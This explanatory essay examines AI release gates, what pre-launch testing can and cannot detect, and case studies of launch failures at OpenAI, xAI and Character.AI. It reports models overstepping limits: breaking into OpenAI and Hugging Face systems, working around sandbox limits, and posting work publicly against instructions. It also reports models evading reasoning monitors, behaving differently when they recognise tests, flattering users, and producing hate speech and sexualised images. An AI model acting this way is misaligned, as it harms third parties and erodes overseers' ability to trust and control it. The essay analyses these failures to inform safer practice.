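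OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break into a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

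The safeguards had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra doing damage without being asked to. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking nearby systems. With its normal safeguards off, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to do this work, and judged that the remaining risk was low enough.

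OpenAI also published some of the evidence against that judgment. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and Astra has more control over what it writes there than Sol had. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Most of this evidence comes from such tests, and Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. Still, monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses, and the monitoring became weaker as the training improved. OpenAI has not said what result would have made it hold Astra back, so outsiders can see that it used the gate but not how strict the gate was.

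Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first, with paying users and developers due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It chose to start with too many restrictions for a model at this level and loosen them later.

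Even a strict review before public release would have come too late to prevent one failure that summer. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test got into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. Under the procedures OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release.

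### Claude Mythos and Anthropic's pause

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* reports that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from broad release because hackers might misuse it. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced that existing safeguards were good enough to release then-current models broadly, and that only models trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity needed tighter controls. The companies were judging different models, so both could have been right. By September, however, OpenAI was restricting the strongest cybersecurity uses of its general model.

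Anthropic later split access between Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems to flag harmful use.

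Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a separate delay on the same day, moving the start of pre-training for the company's next model from November to January. Rojas reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

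The release pause is closer to a true gate, because it ends when the company has met a condition. A delay until a fixed date gives staff more time but doesn't ensure that they finish the work. The drawback is that someone has to decide when the condition has been met, and here that is Anthropic, which has a financial incentive to release its finished models.

### No model is ever finished

Critics of strict gates point out that testers could keep finding faults forever. These critics have some support, because OpenAI's tests of a model built for long tasks missed failures that the company found earlier in 2026.

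But those failures appeared while only a limited group of staff was using the model, so the public never encountered them. OpenAI paused the staff's access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff use was part of the work before launch, and it revealed problems that the company's formal tests had missed.

A gate doesn't require a perfect model either. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can never reduce the risks to zero, but thinks they can make them very small. The developer has to rule out a short list of severe harms to an agreed standard, and can fix minor faults later. The objection does apply to a developer that never says what the standard is, because its staff can't tell when they have finished and its critics can't tell whether it launched too soon.

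### If a rival releases anyway

A developer that delays its launch may lose customers without preventing harm, because a rival may release something just as dangerous. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Fudan University summarises an Anthropic report as saying, similarly, that one laboratory's pause in development would achieve much less than a collective pause that outsiders could verify.

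A delay can be worthwhile even if a rival might cause the same harm anyway. In the open-weight example, the delay prevented 5 units of expected harm, at a loss of 0.5 units. If there is a 60% chance that a rival would cause that harm anyway, the delay still prevents 2 units. It stops being worthwhile only if that chance is above 90%.

A developer can gain time even when a rival is certain to catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the developer of a dangerous hosted model restricts its strongest abilities for those months, software companies can use the time to repair their products, though the delay helps only if that work gets done.

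Amodei adds that a careful company can change its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says that those companies then take more interest in it. As Anthropic's chief executive, he benefits from believing this. There is also some evidence that caution need not be expensive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause. One day's trading can't settle whether caution is expensive, but it is evidence against the claim that investors always punish a delay.

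Some critics think one company's restraint is far from enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Anthropic's steps a move in the right direction, but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. His argument is mainly about building more powerful models, and a release gate does little about that because a company can hold a finished model back from the public and still use it to help build the next one.

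### Who gets the model first

Developers that delay a model's public release usually give it to selected users first. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to share GPT-5.6 first with a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer." This kind of release lets the developer or a government choose which companies gain an advantage. A bank with early access can use a better model than its competitors, and a small company may not know whom to ask for access.

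OpenAI's main reply is that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. Giving a few people early access can then help others who never use the model. For example, OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the affected software's maintainers. Once they fix the flaws, everyone who installs the update will be safer.

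That reply is good for security work but much weaker for other uses. Letting one bank write better reports than another does not protect the public. A developer can reduce this unfairness by restricting the dangerous ability and releasing the rest of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos and OpenAI did with Astra. By contrast, the first stage of the GPT-5.6 release kept the whole model from the public, including people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

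## What tests before launch find and what they miss

Everyone in this dispute accepts that developers should test before launch, but they disagree about how much a clean result proves. A developer has little excuse for leaving faults for the public to find if tests catch nearly everything that matters, but if tests miss a lot, it will inevitably learn about some faults from the public. Whether tests catch a fault depends largely on how common it is and who is likely to run into it.

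### What each kind of test can show

A capability test measures what a model can do. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step cyberattacks and on capture-the-flag puzzles, which involve finding text hidden in a deliberately weak computer system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports steady progress on the puzzles and greater improvement on the simulations, so a tester using only the puzzles would have underestimated the model.

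A high test score shows that a model has the ability being tested, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks that ability. Results also depend on the tools, memory and instructions around the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". The company wants test reports to specify which claim a test can support.

An alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it can. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as a significantly harder scientific problem. A model that can delete a company's files may never do so, and the tester has to judge whether it will from a limited number of invented situations.

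Red teamers try the techniques that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says malicious people might use. One successful attack proves a weakness exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into it.

Developers also run trials with people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and safeguards. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed, but graders never gave a team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this model stayed below Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but he wants to know what score would have crossed it and doubts the method will reveal a truly dangerous model in advance.

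A limited release lets selected people use the model for their own work. Anthropic, for example, first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 users. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic saying that within a few weeks, partners found "many thousands" of software flaws they estimated to be serious. A limited release can reveal uses and faults that no tester thought to look for, but only those this group happens to run into.

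### Ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose a developer runs *n* test conversations and none of them fails. If each conversation has a chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

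Ten thousand clean conversations therefore allow a true failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. What this means in practice depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the three imaginary developers have the following numbers of tests and conversations:

| | Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Conversations after launch | Failures at that rate |
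|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 300,000 |
| Tern | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Marmot | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 million | 900,000 |

Harrow would need 100 million clean tests to bring its figure down to Tern's 30. Marmot is in the worst position because it has as many users as a large company but only a small company's testing budget.

Tests before launch can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing it. After launch, it would occur about 10,000 times in Harrow's billion conversations, which would give Harrow many chances to notice it but also expose many people to it. Tern would expect it to occur once, and has a more than one-in-three chance of never seeing it.

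These failures can differ in how much harm they do. Harrow's 300,000 might be clumsy answers, while any one of Tern's 30 might help somebody break into a hospital. Counting clean conversations is impractical for the worst harms, because Harrow would need about 3 billion of them to be confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. A capability test can give much stronger evidence. If experts try as hard as they can and still can't get a model to do something dangerous, it matters much less how many people ask.

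Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from the same number of questions. They estimate the probability that each question will draw a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether the model passes. If a question draws a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, the model would usually pass an ordinary test on it, but the question is still a warning. The researchers measure how this probability rises from the riskiest 1% of questions to the riskiest 0.1%, then extend the trend to larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but a developer learns much more from such a forecast than from a list of passed questions.

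### Why real use differs from the trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that test conversations are a random sample of the conversations people will have. Real users bring subjects and moods that the testers left out. Attackers break the assumption on purpose by searching for a request that works, which they can then share with thousands of others. Jones and colleagues note that data from an early trial can reduce the mismatch but cannot account for changes in use over time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that forecasts can also go wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

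Harder tests can help developers compare two models, but they reveal little about how often either will fail in public use. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes a set of long conversations that represent real use but are harder than usual, so the company expects lower scores on it.

More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access during cybersecurity tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October.

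OpenAI has a safer way to make tests resemble real use, called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations and replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model. It searches the new replies for failures, estimates how common each kind will be, and checks these forecasts against real use after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the method was more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Tests using deliberately difficult prompts were barely better than chance, at 54%.

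The news site AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations and found a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that its traditional tests had missed. Even if 1.3 million replays showed no failures, there could still be about 2,300 in a billion conversations, but that is far fewer than 300,000. Replaying conversations works least well for models that use tools, because their behaviour depends on files and other systems that the developer has to recreate. People may also ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one. A company launching its first product has no conversations to replay.

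### Dangers that testers caught

Before launching ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, OpenAI asked 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, the researchers made 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and engineers added fixes before launch. About 15% of the attempts succeeded, so a few specialists could find problems in weeks that random conversations might not have revealed in years.

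Government testers have found weaknesses that companies missed. CAISI, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, found flaws in ChatGPT agent that resembled ordinary software bugs. It combined them with an attack on the AI itself and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. Someone who tested the software and the model separately could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

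AISI and CAISI also attacked several versions of the filters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, their findings included ways to disguise dangerous requests and "universal jailbreaks", which work on many requests. Anthropic changed the design of the filters as a result. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI let AISI use versions without the usual refusals so that its testers could examine the other safeguards directly.

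These are successes, and several involve harms that a developer could not undo after launch. But we know about them mostly from companies' own accounts, and a system card can list only the faults that somebody found. Sixteen serious findings may mean that the testers caught nearly everything, or only that there were many faults to find.

### Failures that appeared only in longer use

In July 2026 OpenAI explained why its tests had missed the failures staff encountered in its model for long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, in one case for about an hour, until it found a way around them. Many of the company's safeguards examined one action at a time, but the model could combine steps that each looked acceptable into something nobody would have approved. It also became worse at following its original instructions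 as a task went on.

These failures may not have been rare. A fault that appears in the third hour of a task will escape 10,000 ten-minute tests, however common it is in long tasks, so the 3/*n* rule can't limit how often it might occur there. OpenAI's new safeguards included a monitor that follows the whole task. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged the remaining cases to be minor. The replays show that OpenAI dealt with the failures it knew about, but not what an even longer task would reveal.

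### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that, in one AISI alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes from its pre-release testing that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

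Anthropic has tried to measure, by examining activity inside the model, whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested rather than only considering it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts had a high score for treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the safety results for it.

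Other models can recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the four open-source models would rate the test as more test-like 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

In one experiment, a model's awareness of being tested made it look safer than it was. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes this work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers changed how much the model reasoned about being in a test. It behaved covertly more often when they suppressed this reasoning and less often when they added more of it. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, and warn that dangerous abilities could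 go undetected before launch.

Testers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes giving a model instructions and tools closer to those it would have in real coding work, or adding a test to the end of a real session. But the task itself may still reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges that this may be unavoidable, because many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model given such work therefore has good reason to suspect a test.

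In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real. They studied the AISI incident in which agents acted against real people. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Developers should therefore give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

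### Six months, or a few days

OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes a person familiar with the work who said some of the dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In April 2025, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* relayed a Financial Times report that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models, according to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model affected.

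These periods are hard to compare because testers may see several versions of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it gave more than 100 outside testers various versions of GPT-4o over several months. Windows Central mentions a report that the safety team had little time to test GPT-4o, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the tests. Both accounts could be accurate, since months with early versions don't guarantee enough time with the released version.

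Shorter testing isn't always worse, because a computer can run and grade thousands of conversations in hours, and a developer can reuse tests from one model to the next. But some tests require watching a model work for a week, and experts need time to learn a new model's weaknesses. GPT-4's testers would have missed what they found in the third month if they had stopped after a few days. Such testing is likely to take more time as models do longer tasks.

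By 2026 outside assessors were objecting to when they got access, as well as how long it lasted. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, assessors often tested only the final version shortly before release. That was too late to catch the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during development.

### What outside assessors may see

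In September 2026 Altman promised independent assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The pilot the company announced in November offers less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

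Embedded assessments still give outside testers better terms than a few days with a finished model. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI examining training, tests and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses their right to publicly describe the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit for which Transluce accepts no payment. Its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.

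OpenAI may request redactions from Transluce's report, however, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, though it can report serious faults in them to OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic had even more power over an earlier review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. They also disclose that they relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, which means they could test its reasoning but not whether its evidence was complete.

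Real conversations are the evidence that would help outsiders most, but OpenAI acknowledges that they are often available only to the company that holds them, because they are private.

### Whether a limited trial is enough

Trials with limited groups partly answer the objection that a laboratory can't foresee how people will use a model. OpenAI discovered how its long-running model behaved during hours of real work by having only its own staff use it. A long internal trial can find many of the faults that ordinary use reveals fairly often, while putting far fewer people at risk than a public launch would. But keeping a trial internal doesn't fully protect the public. During one internal test, the model posted its work to a public software project, although OpenAI had told it to share the results only on an internal channel.

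Small trials are much less useful for finding rare faults. If 2,000 testers each have 50 conversations and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in Harrow's billion conversations. Opening the model to a random 1% of Harrow's users would produce 10 million conversations, and a clean result would reduce the number of possible failures to 300. But that trial would already expose two million members of the public to the model. A clean result is also informative only if Harrow would notice the failures, and most real conversations, unlike tests, aren't graded.

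What a developer learns from a trial also depends on who takes part. Employees and trusted partners seldom try to misuse a model, so a developer still needs red teamers to play the attackers. They are also seldom teenagers, and Marmot could hardly recruit unhappy teenagers to find out whether its companion encourages them to stop eating. But Marmot can foresee without a trial that some of them will talk to the companion about food. It can write those conversations before launch, with help from people who treat eating disorders, and see how the companion replies.

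## What happened when developers launched first and fixed later

Several companies have launched AI products without the kind of test that Marmot could write for itself. Others tested, got a warning and launched anyway. Five questions make these cases easier to compare: what failed, how many people it reached, how long the fix took, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether a reasonable test would have found the fault. A reasonable test is one the developer could have thought of and afforded at the time.

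### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked good alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered people and also fuelled their anger, which can be dangerous for someone in a fragile state.

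The company's formal tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that employees called the winning version HH and that trial users were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning: some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly wrong, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. In both accounts, managers heard the doubts and launched HH because its metrics were good.

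A trial like this finds faults that users dislike. People who enjoy flattery don't report it, so a trial ten times as large would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. But a reasonable test existed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models had a section against sycophancy, and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. After the launch, ChatGPT told a user that the idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI could have checked for this kind of response beforehand by showing HH a few dozen terrible business plans.

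About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI withdrew HH, a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o, within about four days of finishing the rollout. It restored GG, the version released in late March, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, and Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. GPT-5, which flattered people less, didn't replace GG until August, so the problem lasted more than four months.

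OpenAI could not undo the harm already done to people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had been talking with ChatGPT about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the HH update, so the widely reported fault in that update cannot explain his death, the best known of the three. We also cannot tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused the crisis and how often the person was merely using it at the time.

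OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The emails were useful, but the company had no way to tell how many similar conversations were going on.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI changed its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over behavioural faults, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and trial users are happy. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

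The later models seem safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at noticing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and there is no matching figure for the spring to show whether the number fell.

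Some customers missed the old model, so OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). By then, GPT-4o was at the centre of nearly a dozen lawsuits, according to Futurism. OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

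### Grok's antisemitic posts

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok began praising Adolf Hitler, making antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped it from posting text that day, deleted posts and removed some of its new instructions.

In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model. The update added instructions, active for 16 hours, to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Some of those posts came from extremists, and Grok copied them.

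Anyone on X could see the results, and screenshots survived after xAI deleted the originals. The company could probably have found the fault in an afternoon by trying the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts. It had good reason to check, because in May, after somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had promised stricter review. Changing a model's standing instructions is one of the fastest fixes a developer has, but any change can introduce a new fault.

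### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's next failure was much larger. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia's lawsuit dates the release of Grok's image generation and editing features to all users to December 2025. People began asking Grok to take photographs of real women and children and remove their clothes. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests exploded.

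In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They used software to detect women and sexual content in 525,000 of these images, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images, sexualised women.

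The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted men and children as well as women. Its definition included people in swimwear, which helps explain the higher figure. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, or about one in 200. Engadget gives the total number of images as 4.6 million, which implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate shows how many of the adults had agreed to the pictures, and both leave out images made privately in Grok's app.

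X restricted Grok in stages. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users. About a week later it announced a ban on using Grok there to put real people in bikinis or similar clothing, though the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the ban applied only where such images were illegal. Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website stayed open for private use.

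Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading photographs of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) relays their finding, published in early February, that Grok still made sexualised and humiliating images in private, even after they warned it that the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still on the platform. xAI sharply reduced the number of public images in just over a week, but months later it had not fully fixed the problem. Blocking new images also does little for a woman whose neighbours or employer have already seen a fake picture of her.

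xAI could have run the Reuters test before launch, since it needed only a photograph and a sentence. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that safety teams at xAI's sister company, X, had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. heise online's *Media report* states that xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with several dozen at rivals. A source told KEYT that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok, and three members of that team announced around the same time that they were leaving.

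X should also have assessed the risk in writing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the dangers of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports and had rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary now responsible for Grok, denies that it was careless. It told Rankin that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. But most people who misused Grok simply asked it for what they wanted, which weakens this defence.

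Official investigations have moved much more slowly than the fixes. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that by 3 February Ofcom had decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and that its researchers then audited how X and Grok behaved. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law on illegal content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026) and had still not concluded it in December. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, 2026).

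On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", intended to win users for a lagging product. No court has ruled on this claim. If it is true, a better test would not have helped much, because the company already knew what the test would have revealed.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

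Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many of them made by other users. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and it attracted about 20 million monthly users with a far smaller staff than OpenAI or Google. The company has said that less than 10% of its users are under 18. That could still mean nearly two million children, and some children give a false age.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October, arguing that it had designed a product that drew children into emotional and sexual relationships with chatbots and had done too little when her son talked about killing himself. Two Texas families sued in December. One family said that after their son complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed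 sympathy for children who kill their parents.

Character.AI fixed the product in steps, often soon after a lawsuit. When Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up that directs people who mention self-harm to a crisis line. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers, and in 2025 it gave parents reports on their children's use. In October 2025 it announced that it would first limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end their access to it by 25 November. The deadline was 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died.

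Because the company hosted its service, it could have removed the feature much sooner for users who said they were minors. It seems to have kept hoping a milder fix would be enough. That hope had some basis, because many teenagers used the app harmlessly and some were upset to lose it. But after each milder fix, children were still using a product whose worst failures were irreversible.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired the founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide in those cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths. There is separate evidence that the product was unsafe for children. In September 2025, two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, little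 more than a week's work for one tester, they recorded 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every five minutes.

People in the industry had seen the danger years before. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and some users became dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was talking about OpenAI's field, but Character.AI built its business on the same kind of companionship.

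### Image generators that nobody could patch

Stability AI could not have done what Character.AI eventually did, because people had been running its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on their own computers since August 2022.

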